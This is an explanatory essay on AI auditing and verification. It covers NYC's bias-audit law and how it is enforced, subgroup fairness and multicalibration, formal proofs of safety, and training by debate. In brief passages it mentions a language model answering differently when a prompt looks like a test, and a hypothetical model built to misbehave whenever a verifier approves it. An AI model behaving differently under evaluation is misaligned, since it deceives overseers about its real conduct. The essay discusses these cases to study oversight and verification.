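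The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. They wrote to employers to check, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

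In the audits they found, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues reported, because they counted any audit with even one low ratio among dozens, and their sample was larger and later. But both samples contain only audits that employers or vendors chose to publish. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

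Employers have a financial reason not to publish a poor audit result. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in it. Certifiers missed the flaw in Infineon's chips because nobody required them to check for it. New York's law did require the relevant test, but employers could avoid the consequences of the result.

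The law also places its duties on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors, who train the models and could change them. A city cannot easily regulate a software company based elsewhere. An auditor may therefore have trouble getting the vendor's data, and the law does not require the vendor to fix what the auditor finds. Vendors still have a commercial reason to keep ratios above 0.8, because their customers might have to publish them.

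### Enforcement, and changes in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published audit report 2024-N-6, on the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the city department had not designed or implemented an effective enforcement system, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

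Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and carried out about a fifth of those in Gerchick and colleagues' sample. A low impact ratio could not have been among the violations, because the law permits any ratio.

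The department relied mainly on complaints but received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. It was also hard for applicants to complain because they seldom know whether a tool has assessed them or whether the law covers that tool. The department made little use of the technical experts available from another city office.

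The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

That position may change under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. The audit requirement has not become stricter. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect city employees,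 but does not change what auditors must calculate.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell applicants about such tools but not to commission bias audits, though courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, New York's own amendments can make an employer liable for a tool's discriminatory impact. The employer has a defence if the tool is job-related and necessary and no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. These rules are harder for courts to apply than an impact ratio, but a company cannot comply with them just by publishing a table.

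The federal government is moving away from measuring disparate impact. In July, the EEOC proposed to end the workforce reports whose categories Local Law 144 uses (EEOC, 2026). Seyfarth notes that the commission's 2–1 vote only began the process and that the reports remain mandatory until the commission issues a final rule. The EEOC also plans to rescind its version of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review.

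New York could still require the impact ratio, since the city never adopted 0.8 as a pass mark, although it might have to restate the categories. But a low ratio would be less likely to lead to a federal case, so employers might be more willing to publish their audits and have less reason to act on them.

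## Subgroup fairness: when auditing is as hard as learning

Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else. It therefore accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people. An auditor who compared the sexes and then the races would find no difference in acceptance rates. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show how a system can look fair on every listed group and still treat some combinations of those groups as badly as possible.

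Courts have faced the same problem. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women argued that the company's seniority system discriminated specifically against Black women. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) reports that the court refused to let them sue on behalf of that combined group, and that the judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

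New York's bias audits would catch the problem in the four-group example, because they must report ratios for combinations of race and sex. But the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no attribute a law adds, and 30 attributes give more than a billion. An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every possible group either, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider groups that a simple rule can describe, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted sum of attributes that exceeds a threshold. A reasonably large sample is enough to estimate how a classifier treats all such groups at once, but it is hard to search through them for the one the classifier treats worst.

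### Why finding a mistreated group is a learning problem

Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness by multiplying a group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the unfairness is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by size keeps tiny groups, whose rates are mostly noise, from dominating the result.

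"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proved that finding an unfair group is computationally equivalent to a well-known problem called weak agnostic learning. A learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a family of simple rules. If some rule in the family predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip, the learner has to find a rule that also beats a coin flip, though perhaps by less. "Agnostic" means the learner doesn't assume that any rule in the family fits the labels well.

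The connection is easiest to see when the classifier accepts half the population. Suppose that a group makes up a share *a* of the population and has an acceptance rate of 1/2 + *b*. We can use the group to predict the classifier's decisions, by guessing "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else. Since half of all people are accepted, the rejection rate outside the group must be 1/2 + *ab*/(1 − *a*). The guess is therefore right with probability

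*a*(1/2 + *b*) + (1 − *a*)(1/2 + *ab*/(1 − *a*)) = 1/2 + 2*ab*.

The product *ab* is the group's unfairness. If *b* is negative, we swap the two guesses. In the example, guessing "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, which is 1/2 + 2 × 0.125.

An auditor with a good learning algorithm can therefore train it to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes. Any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group that the classifier favours or mistreats. Conversely, someone with a good auditing algorithm could take a learning problem in which half the labels are "yes", treat the labels as a classifier's decisions and search for an unfairly treated group. The rule that defines this group predicts the labels better than chance.

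Computer scientists believe that weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for combinations of yes-or-no attributes. If they are right, no auditing algorithm can be both fast and reliable on all data. The difficulty lies in searching through the subgroups, so collecting more data would not help the way it does with the 3/*n* rule for clean tests.

Auditing may be easier on particular kinds of data. Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow a bell curve, and groups made up of everyone on one side of a straight boundary. If the boundary must pass through the centre of the data, an efficient algorithm can find a group whose unfairness is as close to the maximum as the auditor likes. If the boundary can be anywhere, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, even when the auditor only has to say whether a mistreated group exists. That result assumes that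 learning with errors is hard, a problem that is a less structured relative of the one behind the new post-quantum standards.

The positive result can let an auditor prove that a classifier is fair, whereas most of the audits described so far could prove only that a system had failed. Other researchers have developed tests of whether data is sufficiently well behaved for this kind of algorithm. Hsu and colleagues point out that if the data passes such a test and the audit finds no group with significant harm, the auditor can guarantee that the classifier is fair to every group in the family.

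### Putting the auditor inside the training process

Kearns and colleagues also used auditing to build fairer classifiers, through a game between two programs, a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Auditor looks for the group whose false positive rate differs most from the overall rate, given the classifiers trained so far. The Learner then trains a new classifier that minimises its errors plus a penalty for unfairness to the groups already found. The final system uses one of these classifiers, picked at random, for each decision. In theory both programs need a perfect learning algorithm, but Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression instead.

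An experiment applied the game to data about 1,994 US communities, to predict which ones were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The Auditor could define groups using 18 attributes, mostly about race. The game produced a range of classifiers, from one with about 12% error and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with about 21% error and no unfairness that the Auditor could find. For comparison, predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong 30% of the time.

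*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, a 2018 follow-up by Kearns, Neel and colleagues, covered four datasets. On the crime data, unfairness fell from 0.026 to under 0.005 as the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. An unfairness of 0.026 could mean a 26-percentage-point gap in false positive rates for a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data. On three of the four datasets, classifiers trained to be fair on each attribute separately were much less fair to subgroups than the classifiers from the game, so the problem in the four-group example also occurs in practice.

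On an income dataset, the game had not converged after 180,000 rounds, though it still produced some useful compromises. The team measured all the results on the training data.

More fundamentally, an auditor based on regression can miss the worst group, so the unfairness it reports is only a lower bound. Hsu and colleagues note that such shortcuts have no guarantee even in principle. Kearns and colleagues tested theirs by reducing the crime data to two protected attributes and examining 400 groups one by one. The largest unfairness fell from 0.028 to under 0.0028 over about 1,300 rounds, so the shortcut worked in this case. An auditor would need this check more with all 18 attributes, but it would then be impractical.

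### Multicalibration and its correction loop

Equalising false positive rates made the crime predictions less accurate. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a definition that largely avoids this loss of accuracy. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 go on to have the predicted outcome. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen family, including groups that overlap.

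Suppose half the members of a community are certain to repay a loan and the other half are certain not to. A lender that gives every member a score of 0.5 is calibrated for the community as a whole, but it underrates the members who will repay. If the family contains a rule that identifies those members, multicalibration requires the lender to give them accurate scores.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave a method for achieving this:

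1. Start by predicting 0.5 for everyone.
2. Search for a group in the family, and a score, such that the outcomes of the group's members with that score differ noticeably from it on average.
3. Shift those people's scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Step 2 is an audit and step 3 is a repair. The process does eventually end, though this isn't obvious, because correcting one group's scores can spoil the calibration of an overlapping group. The proof tracks the average squared difference between people's scores and their true probabilities.

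Suppose the search finds a set of people who make up a share *m* of the population. Their score is *v*, but their true probabilities average *v* + *δ*. For someone whose true probability is *p*, raising the score to *v* + *δ* reduces the squared error by

(*p* − *v*)² − (*p* − *v* − *δ*)² = 2*δ*(*p* − *v*) − *δ*².

The average of *p* − *v* in this set is *δ*, so the average reduction is 2*δ*² − *δ*² = *δ*². Across the whole population, the squared error falls by *mδ*². It was at most 1/4 at the start, since no true probability is more than 1/2 away from 0.5, and it cannot go below zero. If every correction moves the scores of at least 1% of the population by at least 0.1, each one lowers the error by at least 0.0001, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections. This limit does not depend on the number of groups in the family. In practice the auditor has to estimate *δ* from a sample, so the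 guaranteed reduction per correction is smaller, but the argument still holds.

Another difficulty is that the auditor chooses each search based on earlier corrections, so it may eventually start finding flukes in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues addressed this with techniques from differential privacy. If the answers to the auditor's queries barely depend on any one person's record, patterns found through those answers should also hold for people outside the sample.

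A builder can apply the same loop to an existing model, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the result is at least almost as accurate as the original. Large corrections always improve accuracy. But multicalibration permits error rates to differ between groups whose base rates differ, so it would not have resolved ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

The loop also still requires the hard search. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that building a multicalibrated predictor is, in general, as hard as weak agnostic learning. The obstacle Kearns and colleagues found for auditors therefore affects builders too, and a better learning algorithm would help both.

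### Multicalibration at Meta

For years, few companies used multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich et al., 2025), written mostly by people who work at Meta, attributes this partly to methods that required engineers to list every group in advance. Its method needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It gives those features and the existing model's prediction to a standard algorithm that builds decision trees. The trees find combinations of features and predictions where the model is wrong, and correct its errors there. The process repeats until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

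Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second. In live experiments, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling is a simpler method that applies one correction curve to all predictions. In a comparison across more than 120 models, MCGrad improved a standard measure of prediction error for 88.7% and overall calibration for 86%.

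These figures show that a fairness definition can help a builder who mainly wants better predictions. They measure performance across all users, so they don't show which groups benefited. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that methods of this type do not explicitly identify calibration failures. A company could therefore correct its model without producing the list of misjudged groups that an outside auditor might most want.

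### When checking is harder than building

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, October 2026) shows another difference in difficulty between building and auditing. For some families of groups, it is easier to build a multicalibrated predictor than to measure how far a given predictor is from being multicalibrated. Okoroafor describes this measurement as how a regulator would check a predictor that someone else had trained.

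The builder and the regulator are both assumed to have a fast tool that finds the best-fitting group for any weighted set of examples. With it, Okoroafor's method builds a predictor efficiently. Halving the error takes roughly eight times as much data, compared with about 128 times for the best earlier methods of this kind.

The regulator has to find the group with the largest total error across all the scores. At each score, the predictor might be too high or too low for that group, and the regulator does not know which. Okoroafor's exact method runs one search for every possible pattern of too high and too low, so 20 different scores require 2^20 searches, or about a million. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method is fast in all cases, even for finding an approximate answer. The builder avoids this problem by choosing which predictor to make.

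This is a small formal example of Russell's advice to make safe AI instead of trying to make AI safe. However, the regulator can also change the definition. A stricter version, swap multicalibration, finds the worst group at each score, which can differ from score to score, and adds up these groups' errors. The regulator can then check each score separately, so 20 scores take only 40 searches, although the check may need more data.

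*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) makes a similar choice for models that assign probabilities to many labels. An image classifier can be calibrated for "cat" and for "dog" but not for "cat or dog". Checking every such set of labels with sharp probability cut-offs is as hard as agnostic learning. The paper replaces the sharp cut-offs with gradual ones, which makes an efficient audit possible for any fixed level of precision. When a model fails, the audit also returns evidence that the builder can use to correct it without increasing its squared error. Someone writing an audit standard could therefore ask how much computation it takes to check each candidate definition before choosing one.

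### What the loop takes for granted

In this case auditing is also a way of building, because a failed audit identifies a specific mistake that the builder can correct with simple arithmetic. This depends on a suitable family of groups. If the available attributes cannot distinguish a community's reliable borrowers from the rest, a multicalibrated model can still give them all the same score.

The loop also needs data on what happened to people, which lenders and employers lack for the applicants they turned away. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) adapts the measurements to weaker kinds of labels, but tests them on a fixed list of groups. Even complete data may reflect past discrimination, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address this. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would pass a multicalibration audit even if the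 arrests were biased.

Finally, the system must behave the same way during the audit as it does in use. This is a reasonable assumption for a lender, because a credit score is normally a fixed function of the application. A language model may answer differently when a prompt looks like a test, and the loop would then correct only its answers to testers.

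## Building AI with mathematical proofs of safety

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including inputs no tester would think to try. Nobody knows how to prove much about large neural networks, but a builder can choose a design that makes a proof possible. This is the strongest reason to think theory matters most to builders.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) compares AI with civil engineering. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Inspectors could have closed the weakest bridges, but engineers needed the theory to design stronger ones.

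### Why no auditor can check every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks. It shows that if some programs have a behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

Suppose an auditor had a procedure that could always tell whether a program would ever delete a company's backups. We could write a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes the backups if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The auditor could therefore settle a famous problem in number theory by running the procedure on a few lines of code.

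The same trick works for any program *P*. We write a new program that runs *P* in isolation, so that *P* cannot touch the backups, and then deletes the backups if *P* finishes. An auditor who could determine whether the new program deletes the backups would also learn whether *P* finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

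A builder can choose a design that is easy to prove safe. For example, someone who wants a program that never deletes backups can write one that has no access to them. Many other safe programs may have no proof that anyone can find, but the builder doesn't need to use them.

### Applying the theorem to alignment

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI. They assume there is already a perfect "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even then, no verifier can determine for every AI model whether all of its outputs would pass. To prove this informally, they imagine a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model misbehaves if the verifier approves it and behaves well if the verifier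 rejects it, so the verifier is wrong either way.

They conclude that builders should guarantee alignment through a system's design. A builder can start with components that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network finishes after a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers does too.

A builder can also put a filter around a model, in which a judge checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a standard answer that it accepts. Every output of the system is then acceptable, however opaque the model is, provided that the model always finishes. But as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the hard part is writing the judge. Villa and colleagues' framework for AI agents had the same gap, because it assumed a test for helpful and harmless answers without supplying one. Agents also add two problems.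 A model that runs in a loop may never finish, and a judge that examines one output at a time can miss the combined effect of several. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps, which solves only the first problem.

The theorem is only a limited obstacle to auditors. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether we can decide if a machine is moral or contained. Even where the theorem does apply, an auditor only has to judge one model at a time, and the theorem does not rule out a correct answer about any particular model.

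Real models are also finite. If a model accepts inputs of *L* bits, an auditor could in principle run the judge on the model's output for each of the 2^*L* possible inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because even a prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^800 possibilities. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer this way takes a much larger computer, whose own behaviour would then need checking. They want builders to design systems that can be checked in about 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000.

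The obstacle to proving real systems safe is the amount of work a proof takes. Builders can reduce that work by choosing a design that is easier to analyse, and an auditor with enough authority can make them do so by rejecting any system that comes without a proof.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Melo and colleagues' judge checks only a system's outputs, but people mostly care about their effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose that a "guaranteed safe" AI system should have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

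One of their examples is a self-driving car with a "rulebook" of many rules, ranked by priority. To see how the components fit together, we can use a single rule as the specification: the car must never hit the vehicle in front.

The world model might contain three assumptions:

- The car can slow down by 6 metres per second every second.
- It takes up to half a second to start braking, and does not speed up in that time.
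- The vehicle in front can slow down by at most 8 metres per second every second.

The model allows the driver in front to do anything within the limit, rather than predicting what the driver will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour in general, because they doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and understandable.

The worst case is that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as possible. If the car is travelling at *v* metres per second and the vehicle in front at *u*, the car needs a gap of at least

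*v*/2 + *v*²/12 − *u*²/16.

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the other vehicle covers. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour, the gap must be at least 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres.

A neural network can still drive the car. Before each action, a small program checks whether the gap to the vehicle in front would remain large enough in the worst case, and brakes if it would not. Braking from a safe gap keeps the gap safe, so a car that starts at a safe distance never hits the vehicle in front, and proving this doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

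However, the proof holds only if the world model is right. If the vehicle in front hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the car needs a gap of 90 metres. If instead the car's own brakes are worn and slow it by only 5 metres per second each second, it needs about 49. A car 34 metres behind would crash in either case, even though the proof contained no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues want cars to monitor whether the assumptions still hold, and to switch to a backup system with a more limited specification when they don't.

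They also suggest a way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is only about 96.5% for the whole hour. To reduce the risk to one in a million per hour, ε would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion.

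By the 3/*n* rule, an auditor using driving records to establish this would need about three million hours in which the assumptions never failed. Testing the car directly for crashes would take just as long. The advantage of the proof is that engineers can test the assumptions separately, for instance by measuring the brakes on a track, and don't have to repeat those tests whenever the company retrains the network.

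Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

### Proof-carrying code

If builders have to supply proofs, auditors need an easy way to check them. Necula and Lee (1996) solved a version of this problem for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The kernel, the core of an operating system, sometimes has to run code from an untrusted source. In their scheme, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before running the code.

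Suppose the policy allows a program to read only entries 0 to 99 of a table. The program starts with *i* at 0, then repeatedly reads entry *i* and adds 1 to *i*, stopping when *i* reaches 100. The supplier attaches the claim that *i* is never negative. The checker confirms that the claim is true at the start and that adding 1 cannot make it false. Since the program reads an entry only when *i* is below 100, it stays within the permitted range. In a long program, the right claims may be hard for the supplier to find, but the checker only has to confirm a series of simple steps.

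Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated a compiler that turned Java programs into machine code and generated the proofs automatically. The receiving computer independently calculated what the proof had to establish, so a supplier could not attach a valid proof about some other program.

Proof-carrying code avoids the limit that Rice's theorem places on auditors. The kernel never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, because it rejects every program that lacks a valid proof, including some that are safe. The builder does the difficult work of producing the proof, and the auditor needs a precise policy, a reliable checker and the authority to reject programs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code, so people could trust a proof that was too long for them to read.

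### AI-written proofs in 2026

Until recently, writing such proofs for large systems took too much skilled labour. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly this has changed in mathematics. People spent about 20 work-years writing a computer-checkable proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. That proof was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This proof took 11 days and contained 13 million lines in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs.

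In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof assistant Lean. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture is roughly that some problems with many simultaneous constraints are extremely hard to approximate, even poorly. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had understood the proof yet. Auditors could soon similarly have a proof that a system meets its specification but no idea why it works.

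Checking these proofs can be difficult. Kevin Buzzard (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026) ran out of memory trying to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a 96-core machine from Anthropic. Checkers can also have bugs. In July, Lean accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) reports that a week-old version of an independent checker, which had a different bug, also accepted it. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. Using two checkers still helps, because a false proof then has to exploit a flaw in each.

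A bigger problem for safety is that a checker can only confirm the statement it is given. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) reports a similar experiment, which used subtraction to deliberately misstate Goldbach's conjecture. For natural numbers, Lean treats 6 − 20 as 0, so the misstated version counted 3 and 3 as a pair of primes that add up to 20. Six checkers accepted the proof, correctly, because the misstated version is true.

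Such mismatches also occur in real work. Buzzard found that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Confirming the statement of another AI-written proof, of a classification in algebra, would require checking about 5,600 lines of definitions. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result about fluids did not correspond to the written one. That would matter to an auditor who relied on the written argument to understand why a system was safe, but not to someone who only needs the theorem.

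Mathematicians agreed on a precise statement of the Unique Games Conjecture without being able to prove it. There is no comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to be harmless, and searching for proofs cannot reveal the right one. Proof search also cannot determine how well a car's brakes work. The proof checker Lean would accept a proof about stopping distances even if someone had entered the braking rate as 60 instead of 6. As proofs become easier to produce, more of an auditor's work will therefore consist of checking specifications and assumptions.

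### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA, a British research funding agency, launched a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas, with David Dalrymple as its director. The programme's 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would play a similar role to the small program in the driving example.

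The programme has since become much less ambitious about controlling AI. ARIA cancelled its £18m machine learning part and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that ARIA could no longer assume developers might choose not to publicly release AI with dangerous uses. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, also writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

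The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22m for eight projects on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. This is a sensible start because engineers can describe a computer system far more completely than they can a city street. There is also a precedent in an earlier American programme, where software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

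ARIA is still building and testing its tools, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA highlights an earlier project on drug supply chains, whose team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI systems. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet show that mathematical guarantees of safety work for advanced AI.

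### Critics of formal verification

ARIA blamed the pace of AI progress for its change of plan, but some critics think the original goal was unrealistic anyway. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the most serious threats from AI involve the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to rule out failures caused by bugs in the lander's software. But Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so the proof did not cover the other 80%.

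Biology is harder still. Dickson discusses a proposal to prove that the risk from a given DNA sequence is below some limit, and argues that such a proof would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

One commenter objected that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose easier goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A builder could have the machine check each order against a list of those pathogens, without modelling the human body. But the list would not include a pathogen that an AI system had just invented.

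Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form no auditor can read.

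Dickson also asks how an auditor would know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. A hidden change to a circuit could make the proof irrelevant. Someone using a chatbot over the internet is even less able to tell which system is answering. Proof-carrying code solves this problem only for software that the auditor's own computer receives and runs. Ammann's plan treats the general problem as an open challenge, so auditors may still need to inspect hardware and data centres.

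In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. Omohundro's main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks by designing software and hardware that people can verify. An untrusted AI could propose a design together with a proof, and a trusted system could check the proof before anyone used the design. This is proof-carrying code on a larger scale, and it doesn't require a proof that the AI itself is aligned.

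Another commenter, who supports proof-carrying code, pointed out that this approach works only for properties the supplier can specify. A supplier can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but cannot even specify that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the requests that trigger the bug may look ordinary.

Companies would also have to be willing to use the verified systems. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but argues that using it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* offers a possible compromise. Tegmark describes training a neural network to add numbers, automatically converting what it learned into ordinary code, and proving that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. He also wants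 to make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without a quantitative limit on its risks. Under such a law, a regulator's demand for proofs would determine what companies could build.

Addition is an easy case because it has an agreed definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be much harder, because the effects of advice depend on many facts about the world. A builder could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but someone would then need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

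## Training by debate, and the safety case built on it

Debate is a way of training an AI system to answer honestly when people cannot check the answers themselves. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one because an opponent can attack its weakest part. Honesty is supposed to be the winning strategy, so nobody has to write a test for it in advance.

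*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. One system writes the code, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes only the step that calls an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

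### How much a judge can check

If a debater could make any of ten points at each of eight steps, there would be 100 million possible lines of argument, but the judge follows only one. When both sides argue well, that one line can be enough to judge by, much as a single game between strong Go players is evidence of which moves were best.

Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time and one adviser can check answers that have a short proof. For example, an adviser can prove that a school timetable without clashes exists by producing one. With two opposing debaters, the same judge can decide every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can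 force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply, but two debaters can play the game in front of the judge.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for a question of *n* bits, the judge needs to inspect only O(log *n*) bits of the debate transcript. This upper limit on what the judge must read rises by a fixed amount each time the question doubles in length.

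But the 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

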